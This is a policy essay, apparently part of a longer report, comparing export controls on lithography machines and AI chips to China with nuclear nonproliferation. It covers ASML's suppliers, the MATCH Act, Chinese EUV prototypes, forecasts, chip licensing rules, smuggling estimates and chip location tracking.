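The principle of EUV lithography is public, and researchers have published work on it for decades. The hard part is getting all the components to work together day after day in a factory. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, count more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers behind ASML. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research institutes from 2006, according to Heise, but Samsung and TSMC did not introduce EUV commercially until 2018 and 2019. ASML almost ran out of money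 in the meantime. Raising the light source's power from 11 watts to between 125 and 150 watts took about six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, and the source was still far too weak for high-volume production.

### One maker and several governments

EUV technology has fewer holders than enrichment technology ever has, which helps in withholding it. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon also worked on EUV but never sold a machine commercially. Even in immersion DUV, where Nikon still sells a few machines, ASML had 98.7% of the market in 2024, according to data that Low and colleagues cite.

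ASML in turn depends on companies it could not quickly replace. A subsidiary of the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors. It works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser for the light source, and much of the rest of the source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in ASML to keep EUV development going before it earned anything.

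A refusal to sell EUV machines is easy to maintain because only ASML makes them. If Urenco declines to sell a country an enrichment plant, the country can ask Russia, so nuclear suppliers have to agree among themselves to refuse. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, Germany could probably block exports of the mirrors and lasers, and the United States has rules that cover foreign products containing American technology. Any of the three could hold up a sale.

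### From one cancelled order to the MATCH Act

*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece by Amuse on X, gives the fullest account of how the refusal to sell EUV machines to China began. During President Trump's first term, ASML was due to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. Low and colleagues confirm that the United States pushed the Netherlands into blocking the sale in 2019. As with the nuclear suppliers' restraint, no treaty required the Dutch to block it.

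The controls then spread to older machines. In 2023 the Dutch restricted the top-end DUV models, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. In September 2024 they took over Washington's licensing of two more immersion models. China had already been stocking up, and its share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. One estimate puts China's stock of DUV machines at 340 or more, whereas in late 2023 it was less than half as large.

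The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in the United States Congress in April 2026, would stop most of the remaining trade in immersion machines. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and to Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Tom's Hardware. The Senate version gives allies 150 days after enactment to adopt comparable rules, plus an extension of up to 90 days. If they don't, and the government certifies that diplomatic options have run out and that delay would do real harm, the Commerce Department must impose the restrictions on foreign companies itself. The House version gives allies 240 days.

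By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that he aimed to make sure the act did not pass, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission has also objected. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29.1% in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over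 MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

Servicing may matter more than new sales. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, and the ASML machines already in China produce every advanced chip the country makes. The Senate bill of April would have required a licence for repairs, software updates and other technical help at the named factories, and set a policy of refusing applications. Negotiators have since softened this. Eastland reports that companies will need American permission to service restricted machines but will not face an outright ban. The size of the concession depends on how the Commerce Department handles the applications.

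There is a good argument for caution about ending ASML's service in China. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times article, expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines there, they would probably pass to a Chinese competitor, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data. ASML's service now works a little like the black-box terms on which Urenco supplies centrifuges to the United States and France, because the customer gets a working machine and has little reason to learn how to repair it. Ending the service would slow Chinese production, perhaps quite soon, but it would also give the machines' owners a reason to take them apart.

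### China's hold over rare earths

China can retaliate against the factories of suppliers that refuse to sell to it, something the states refused by nuclear suppliers could seldom do. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and optical parts, and refines an even larger share. ASML and its suppliers need rare earths for, among other things, the magnets in the motors that move the wafer stage.

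In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The ministry would review applications case by case if the goods were for making chips at 14 nm or below, or for making the equipment that produces them. The rule copied the American practice of claiming authority over foreign products because of what they contain. Weeks later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the rule for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its own controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. China kept a separate licensing requirement for seven rare earths, which it had introduced in April 2025.

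The threat worked, at least in that Washington made a concession, but it will probably weaken. Each lithography machine contains only small amounts of these metals, so companies can stockpile them, and other countries can build mines and refineries in less time than China needs to copy an EUV machine. Until they do, tightening lithography controls again could deprive the holders of parts for the machines they are protecting.

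### What Chinese engineers have built

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished building a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light but has not made working chips, and it is far larger than ASML's machines. The official target for making working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic.

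The project relied heavily on people and parts from ASML. Huawei has tried to recruit ASML engineers on a large scale since at least 2020, and some now work in China under false names, according to Heise's summary of the Reuters report. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light-source technology. A source told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The team also salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take parts apart and reassemble them to learn how they work. ASML's contracts forbid former employees from sharing its secrets, but it can hardly enforce them in China, and privacy laws limit how closely it can track those employees.

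This resembles Khan's theft from Urenco. The designs he stole were enough to start Pakistan's enrichment programme, whereas a group of ASML's former engineers, with real ASML parts, has so far produced extreme-ultraviolet light but no chips. The main obstacle is apparently the mirrors, which Chinese suppliers can't yet make as precisely as Zeiss.

In a second project, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited a light source in Shanghai in the autumn of 2026 but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of over 15 watts, more than 100 hours of continuous running and 90% domestic components. No outsider has verified these claims. Even if the output is real, it is about a fortieth of the 600 watts in a current ASML machine, so exposing a wafer would take correspondingly longer.

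The real gap is probably wider. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, after the collecting mirror has lost much of the light, and Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured it at the plasma. The company's own figures support this, because a 1,000-watt laser that converts a little over 2% of its energy into EUV light yields about 20 watts at the plasma, which leaves almost no room for losses before the focus. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that announcements like this may partly be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

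China is much further along with immersion DUV. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, had begun making these machines and was due to produce about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The company had absorbed teams from China's two main lithography firms, SMEE, founded in 2002, and Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei. Leading Chinese chipmakers expected their first deliveries in 2026. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

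The leading Chinese design also relies on projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to a Financial Times report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came from old ASML machines or through intermediaries, there may not be enough of them to keep building 20 machines a year for long.

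### How long a copy might take

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most careful public forecast, by Low and colleagues. They estimate when Chinese machines will support large-scale commercial production at 7 nm with immersion DUV and at 5 nm with EUV. They start from how long the same work took the existing industry, above all ASML.

The forecast of when China will mass-produce these machines uses two methods. The first starts from the year China began work on a technology and adds the years the industry took to get from its first work to mass production. The second matches China's latest prototype to the most similar old ASML machine and adds the years ASML took to get from that machine to mass production. Each method gives an early and a late date.

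| Chinese milestone | Interval taken from the existing industry | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV at 7 nm | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV at 7 nm | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to the same point | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV at 7 nm | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to a model capable of 7 nm (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
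| DUV at 7 nm | 11 years, from the same machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV at 5 nm | 23 years, from an industry research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | China's industrial plan of 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV at 5 nm | The same 23 years | Huawei's move into chip equipment, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV at 5 nm | 12 years, from an ASML demonstration machine of 2008 to 2020 | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
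| EUV at 5 nm | 14 years, from an ASML demonstration machine of 2006 to 2020 | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

They conclude that a forecast should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that predicting either in the 2020s requires strong reasons.

The estimate rests on essentially one company's history and depends heavily on the choice of starting year. Counting from 2002 includes years in which SMEE achieved very little, so the rows that begin from a prototype seem more informative. Even those rows may overstate the prospects of China's EUV effort, because ASML had suppliers who could make more of every part, while the Shenzhen team salvaged many of its parts.

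Low and colleagues treat these dates as a baseline and list reasons to adjust them. Chinese engineers know which approaches failed, so they don't have to repeat, for example, ASML's attempt to use xenon before it settled on tin. Hackers have broken into ASML several times. The Chinese state will pay for work that has no business case, and one national fund is looking to invest $48 billion in chips, including lithography. AI may also speed up the software and simulation work.

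On the other hand, China's suppliers lack the decades of experience that Zeiss and Trumpf had before EUV began. Chinese photoresist makers have less than 1% of the market even for DUV resists. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography machines when they could get ASML's, and toolmakers learn mostly from machines running in real factories. Most of the later nuclear weapons projects failed, which is a further reason not to assume that a latecomer will be quicker.

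Other forecasters are more optimistic about China, at least for DUV. The bank UBS expects China to have high-volume immersion DUV within two to five years but no EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

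Much of the disagreement comes from what people count. ASML itself had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's date of 2030 and Low and colleagues' date of the late 2030s could both be right. The disagreement over DUV is more substantial, and the news since June favours the earlier dates. Low and colleagues said the best sign of progress would be chipmakers adopting domestic machines, and the planned deliveries would meet that test if the machines go into regular production. Still, five or even 25 machines are few compared with the 340 already in the country. A reasonable guess is the early 2030s for DUV and some time after 2035 for commercial EUV.

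### Printing advanced chips without EUV

China already makes advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light. An immersion DUV machine can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure, according to TrendForce (2026). To print finer features, the chipmaker prints a set of widely spaced lines, then prints a second set in the gaps between them. Repeating the process gives a denser pattern than a single exposure could, so immersion machines can reach the 7 nm generation. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion DUV in 2018.

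Every additional exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones, and small errors accumulate. The Hindustan Times article reports that people in the industry put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40% with this method, compared with the usual 80%. If a layer needs four DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, each usable chip takes ten exposures (4 / 0.4) instead of 1.25 (1 / 0.8), or eight times as many for that layer. SMIC is using its DUV machines well beyond what ASML designed them for, and American Affairs describes the yields as often low and inconsistent.

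China's chipmakers may not be able to advance much further without EUV. Low and colleagues report that SMIC has tried to reach the 5 nm generation but has not achieved a viable yield. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein says China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. TSMC, which uses EUV, now produces chips at 2 nm.

### Why a crude EUV machine is not enough

A state that wants a bomb needs a fixed amount of fissile material. If its centrifuges have a fortieth of the capacity of good ones, it can build forty times as many and produce the same amount of equally enriched uranium. This is why withholding good centrifuges has done so little to stop determined governments.

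A chipmaker can't make up for poor EUV machines as easily. With a 15-watt source, it would need roughly forty machines to do the exposure work of one, and each ASML machine costs 160 to 200 million euros even though ASML has mastered making them. Adding machines also wouldn't reduce defects. A chip passes through lithography many times, and a fault in any layer can ruin it. If a chip has 20 critical layers and each comes out right 99% of the time, 82% of the chips work. At 95% per layer, 36% do. The standard also rises, because a chip that is good enough today has to compete with better and cheaper ones in a few years.

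The long lead time for commercial machines is therefore the important one for AI, though it matters little in the nuclear case. To train frontier models, a country needs AI chips produced at commercial volumes and yields, and refusing it the machines needed to produce them that way holds it back.

Withholding EUV machines limits how many good chips China can make and raises their cost, but it doesn't prevent China from making AI chips. Some dangerous uses of AI may need only a fixed and fairly modest amount of computing, and chips made with DUV machines already supply some of that. The Chinese government can also pay for low yields for as long as it likes.

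### Finding the machines

ASML has sold roughly 40 to 50 EUV machines a year since 2021, to a few customers. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in the holds of large cargo planes and needs extensive installation and calibration (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly worried in June 2026 that one might have reached China, ASML categorically denied it and some people in the industry laughed at the idea. A stolen machine would be of little use anyway, because it needs ASML's engineers and spare parts to run properly.

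A centrifuge plant is far easier to hide than a lithography machine. ASML knows where every machine it has sold is meant to be, and its engineers visit them regularly. No nuclear inspector has such a complete list. If American rules pushed those engineers out of Chinese factories that use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the West would lose some of its best information about what happens there.

Components and people are much harder to track than machines. The Shenzhen team bought ASML parts through layers of middlemen, and its machine existed for most of a year before the public heard of it. A Chinese EUV machine would have no foreign supplier keeping a customer list or making service visits. Mostly ASML's machines are therefore easy to inspect, and this will matter less as China learns to build others.

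### The same machine for phones and AI

An EUV machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask. The early commercial machines mostly made smartphone chips, and the same models now make AI chips. An outsider watching a machine run could not tell which kind of chip it was making without seeing the mask or the finished wafer, and chipmakers guard both. At an enrichment plant, by contrast, an inspector can measure how enriched the uranium is.

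The overlap is even wider for DUV machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it would need new DUV machines to make more. The MATCH Act would restrict the supply of these chips and of older memory chips in order to limit a much smaller number of AI processors.

Most countries can get the benefit of an EUV machine without owning one, which is the other half of this test. They buy chips from TSMC or Samsung, or products that contain them. China is the exception, because the United States also restricts the AI chips it can buy. Countries without enrichment plants can buy reactor fuel on the market, but China has no equivalent for these chips, so it has a much stronger reason to spend ten years and many billions on a machine of its own.

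## Leading-edge AI chips

Withholding lithography machines limits how many advanced chips a country can make, but the chips must also be withheld to limit how many it can buy. Chips are also the component easiest to compare with bomb material. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. They would also verify the disposal of broken or obsolete chips to prevent secret resale.

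### The case for the comparison

The reasoning behind such proposals comes largely from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that computing hardware is highly detectable, excludable and quantifiable. They don't rate data, algorithms, skilled people or finished models high on all three.

Hardware is detectable because training a frontier model takes a large data centre. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it by declining to sell it, blocking a customer's access or unplugging it. While one customer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Ideas are much harder to confine. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Hardware is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates, how much memory it has and how quickly it exchanges data with other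 chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* adds that compute determines what an AI model can do, much as the amount of fissile material determines a bomb's yield. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because newer models usually have both more compute and better training methods, and the correlation can't separate their effects.

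The proposal also has a different target from existing controls. It is meant to keep chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, while American law is meant to keep them from China. According to the proposal, China might guard its own chips for the same reason, just as the United States wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium. China is a much harder case than a terrorist group, which would struggle to buy, house and power ten thousand chips, because China has money, engineers, data centres and willing middlemen. Nearly all the evidence on chip controls comes from China.

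### Few designers and millions of chips

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Google now has a large line of its own chips, TPUs, which it develops with the American company Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Their combined computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a yardstick. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers divide another chip's peak speed by the H100's to get its value in "H100-equivalents". The measure ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

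The two big chip designers are both American and both rely on TSMC to make their chips, so having a second one doesn't weaken a refusal to sell much. The US government can block an American company's sales by itself, whereas the nuclear suppliers need dozens of governments to agree. US rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

The number of chips is a bigger obstacle to withholding them. At its latest quarterly rate, Broadcom alone ships over 3 million TPUs a year, or more than 60,000 for every EUV machine ASML sells. Nvidia's chips also pass through server makers, distributors, data-centre owners and resellers, any of whom can divert them.

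### American rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. The speed of data exchange matters because developers spread a training run over thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections, which remained legal. A year later, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch chips reaching China through other countries.

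The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. A less powerful chip also needs one if it has enough performance per square millimetre, which stops designers from avoiding the requirement by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below these lower limits. The figures in the table follow from the makers' published specifications.

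| Chip | On sale from | TPP (approximate) | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, designed for China | 2024 | 2,400 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2022 and 2024 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200, of the Blackwell generation | late 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world with the Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy freely. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and China and other sensitive destinations could expect refusal. Small buyers were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A company with a general authorisation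 to build data centres abroad had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

This rule was the closest thing AI has had to the nuclear suppliers' guidelines. But it sorted countries by name, whereas the guidelines list conditions that any state can in principle meet, and it gave countries in the middle group no obvious way to move up. The rule was never tested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

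US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended this as a way to take market share from Huawei by selling China "lagging" chips (Eastland 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). The administration pointed out that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chip.

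The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States faced a 25% tariff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

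BIS tightened its policy again on 16 November 2026, requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). American companies that ship to the five countries for their own use are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress may go further with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that the Act is due to go into the same defence bill as the MATCH Act. It was not yet law in early December.

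### What China has bought legally

The early rules slowed Nvidia's business in China but did not shrink it. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that China's share of the company's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, while Chinese spending on its products rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Sales collapsed later. H20 chips brought in only about $50 million in the third quarter of Nvidia's 2025–26 financial year, partly because Beijing was steering state bodies away from Nvidia.

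Beijing also held up imports of the H200. By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, and the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

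Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips. For most of 2026, then, China's own limit on legal H200 sales was the tightest.

Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which the American rules allow. CNA puts their total list price at over $35 billion. The rules limit the performance of each chip but not how many a customer buys, so a rich customer can partly compensate by buying more. The compensation is only partial because training on many weak chips requires moving more data between them, so the chips spend more of their time waiting.

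### Chinese AI chips

Huawei can design chips that come fairly close to Nvidia's older ones on paper, but making enough of them is harder. Its Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while American officials thought it could make no more than about 200,000. Even if Huawei had met its target and every chip had been a 910C, the total would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is as much computing power as Broadcom now ships in two weeks.

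Epoch AI describes China's chip supply as high in defects and divided among many developers, which makes large training runs difficult but not impossible. Industry sources quoted in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) said Chinese chips were better suited to inference and could not match the H200 for training.

Beijing appears to agree. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could import a limited number of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. The government is weighing up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers, so it would be unlikely to allow these imports if Chinese chips were good enough for training.

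Huawei's plans give a rough idea of the lead time. In September 2025 it announced a series of new chips, including the Ascend 960, planned for late 2027. The promised speed implies a TPP of about 16,000, close to that of the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. On this measure China is about five years behind, if Huawei keeps to its schedule and can manufacture the chip in quantity. Both conditions are doubtful, since China's factories lack EUV machines and the country makes very little high-bandwidth memory.

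Five years is about as long as a competent state once needed to make weapon-grade uranium, but the result is worth less, because by late 2027 Huawei's 960 would be competing with Nvidia chips several generations newer than the H100. Russia, Iran and North Korea, which the American rules also cover, make nothing comparable to Huawei's chips, so their lead times are much longer than China's.

### Seeing a data centre

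Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100s. Nvidia's standard eight-chip system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Such facilities can be as big as several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. They also need permits and a negotiated power supply. A centrifuge plant is far easier to hide, so in this respect chips are much better suited to being withheld than enrichment technology.

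*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could bury one or put it inside another industrial site, although nobody has yet demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer. Spreading a training run over many smaller sites might also become practical. A thousand H100s need little more than a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building can supply.

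Overhead images also don't show which chips are inside a building or what they are being used for. This matters most in China, where data centres are numerous and legal. Enforcing the controls depends on knowing whether a given hall contains Huawei's chips, licensed Nvidia chips or smuggled ones, and China has no reason to let American inspectors in.

### How many chips smugglers move

Single chips are easy to smuggle. An eight-chip server is roughly the size of a small refrigerator and looks much like other office equipment. Nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors at ports can pick up, as Sastry and colleagues point out, but chips do not.

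In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first widely used estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. Its probabilistic model extrapolated from known cases and produced a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS (2025) calculated that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year at the median estimate, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%.

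Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reports by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. The median is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The lower end is fairly secure because it is close to the documented total, though some of the documents are accusations that no court has tested. The upper end depends on assumptions about how much smuggling investigators miss.

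Trade statistics are another way to look for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling. The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a server shipped through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China.

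The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The chips may have been smuggled into China, but Chinese companies could also rent them in other countries, and the patterns don't distinguish between the two.

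In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, prosecutors allege that they used forged documents to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia in 2024 and 2025, and dummy equipment to pass audits. Days later the authorities arrested three other people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, accusing them of falsely certifying that the machines were not bound for China. At that order's price of about $227,000 a server, the Super Micro case would involve about 11,000 servers, or about 88,000 chips if each held the usual eight.

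The allegation about dummy equipment is the most worrying one for anyone who hopes to copy nuclear inspections. An auditor who only counts boxes and checks serial numbers could miss an empty server. To be sure, auditors would have to switch on and test each machine.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip has one advantage over a kilogram of uranium, which is that a designer can make it answer questions. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so over a fibre network a reply that takes t milliseconds for the round trip comes from at most

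100 × t km

away. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, while one that was really in Singapore could answer in two or three. A dishonest owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up enough to make the chip look nearer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says a chip could use several such servers to establish its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not near a border such as the one between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The method also depends on the key staying secret. If an owner extracted it, a computer left behind in Singapore could answer for the chip.

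*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests chips that need regular permission to keep working, and chips that connect only to others on an approved list. It claims that these features would reduce the number of working chips in smugglers' hands, but not that they would be perfectly secure.

American legislators have chosen a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let companies count some existing security practices towards compliance. The version due to go into the defence bill directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

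Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the committee's text. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It could also accept "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the concern about audit timing is sound, especially after the allegation about dummy servers.

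The industry's technical objection to chip tracking is now much weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but at the end of November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for government audits.

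Many of the chips already smuggled lack a tracking feature, and their owners have no reason to install one. Tracking also makes American chips less attractive to Beijing, which reportedly already worries that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities. This is a drawback for anyone who wants China to depend on American chips, though it matters little to those who oppose selling there at all.

Other measures rely on people to supply information. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Malaysia says its data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use. Chip controls need this kind of help from the countries the chips pass through, whereas ASML can account for nearly all of its machines by itself.

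### How a stock of chips ages

Stolen chips lose their value much faster than stolen bomb material, which stays useful indefinitely because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a smuggled stock equal to 10% of the world's new computing power in one year would equal less than 1% of the new computing power added three years later (10% / 2.5³ ≈ 0.6%). Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is about a third of what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

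The best reason to think a leaky control can still work is that a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep smuggling chips, in growing quantities, while investigators learn its routes. If it stops for two or three years, it falls far behind with the chips it has.

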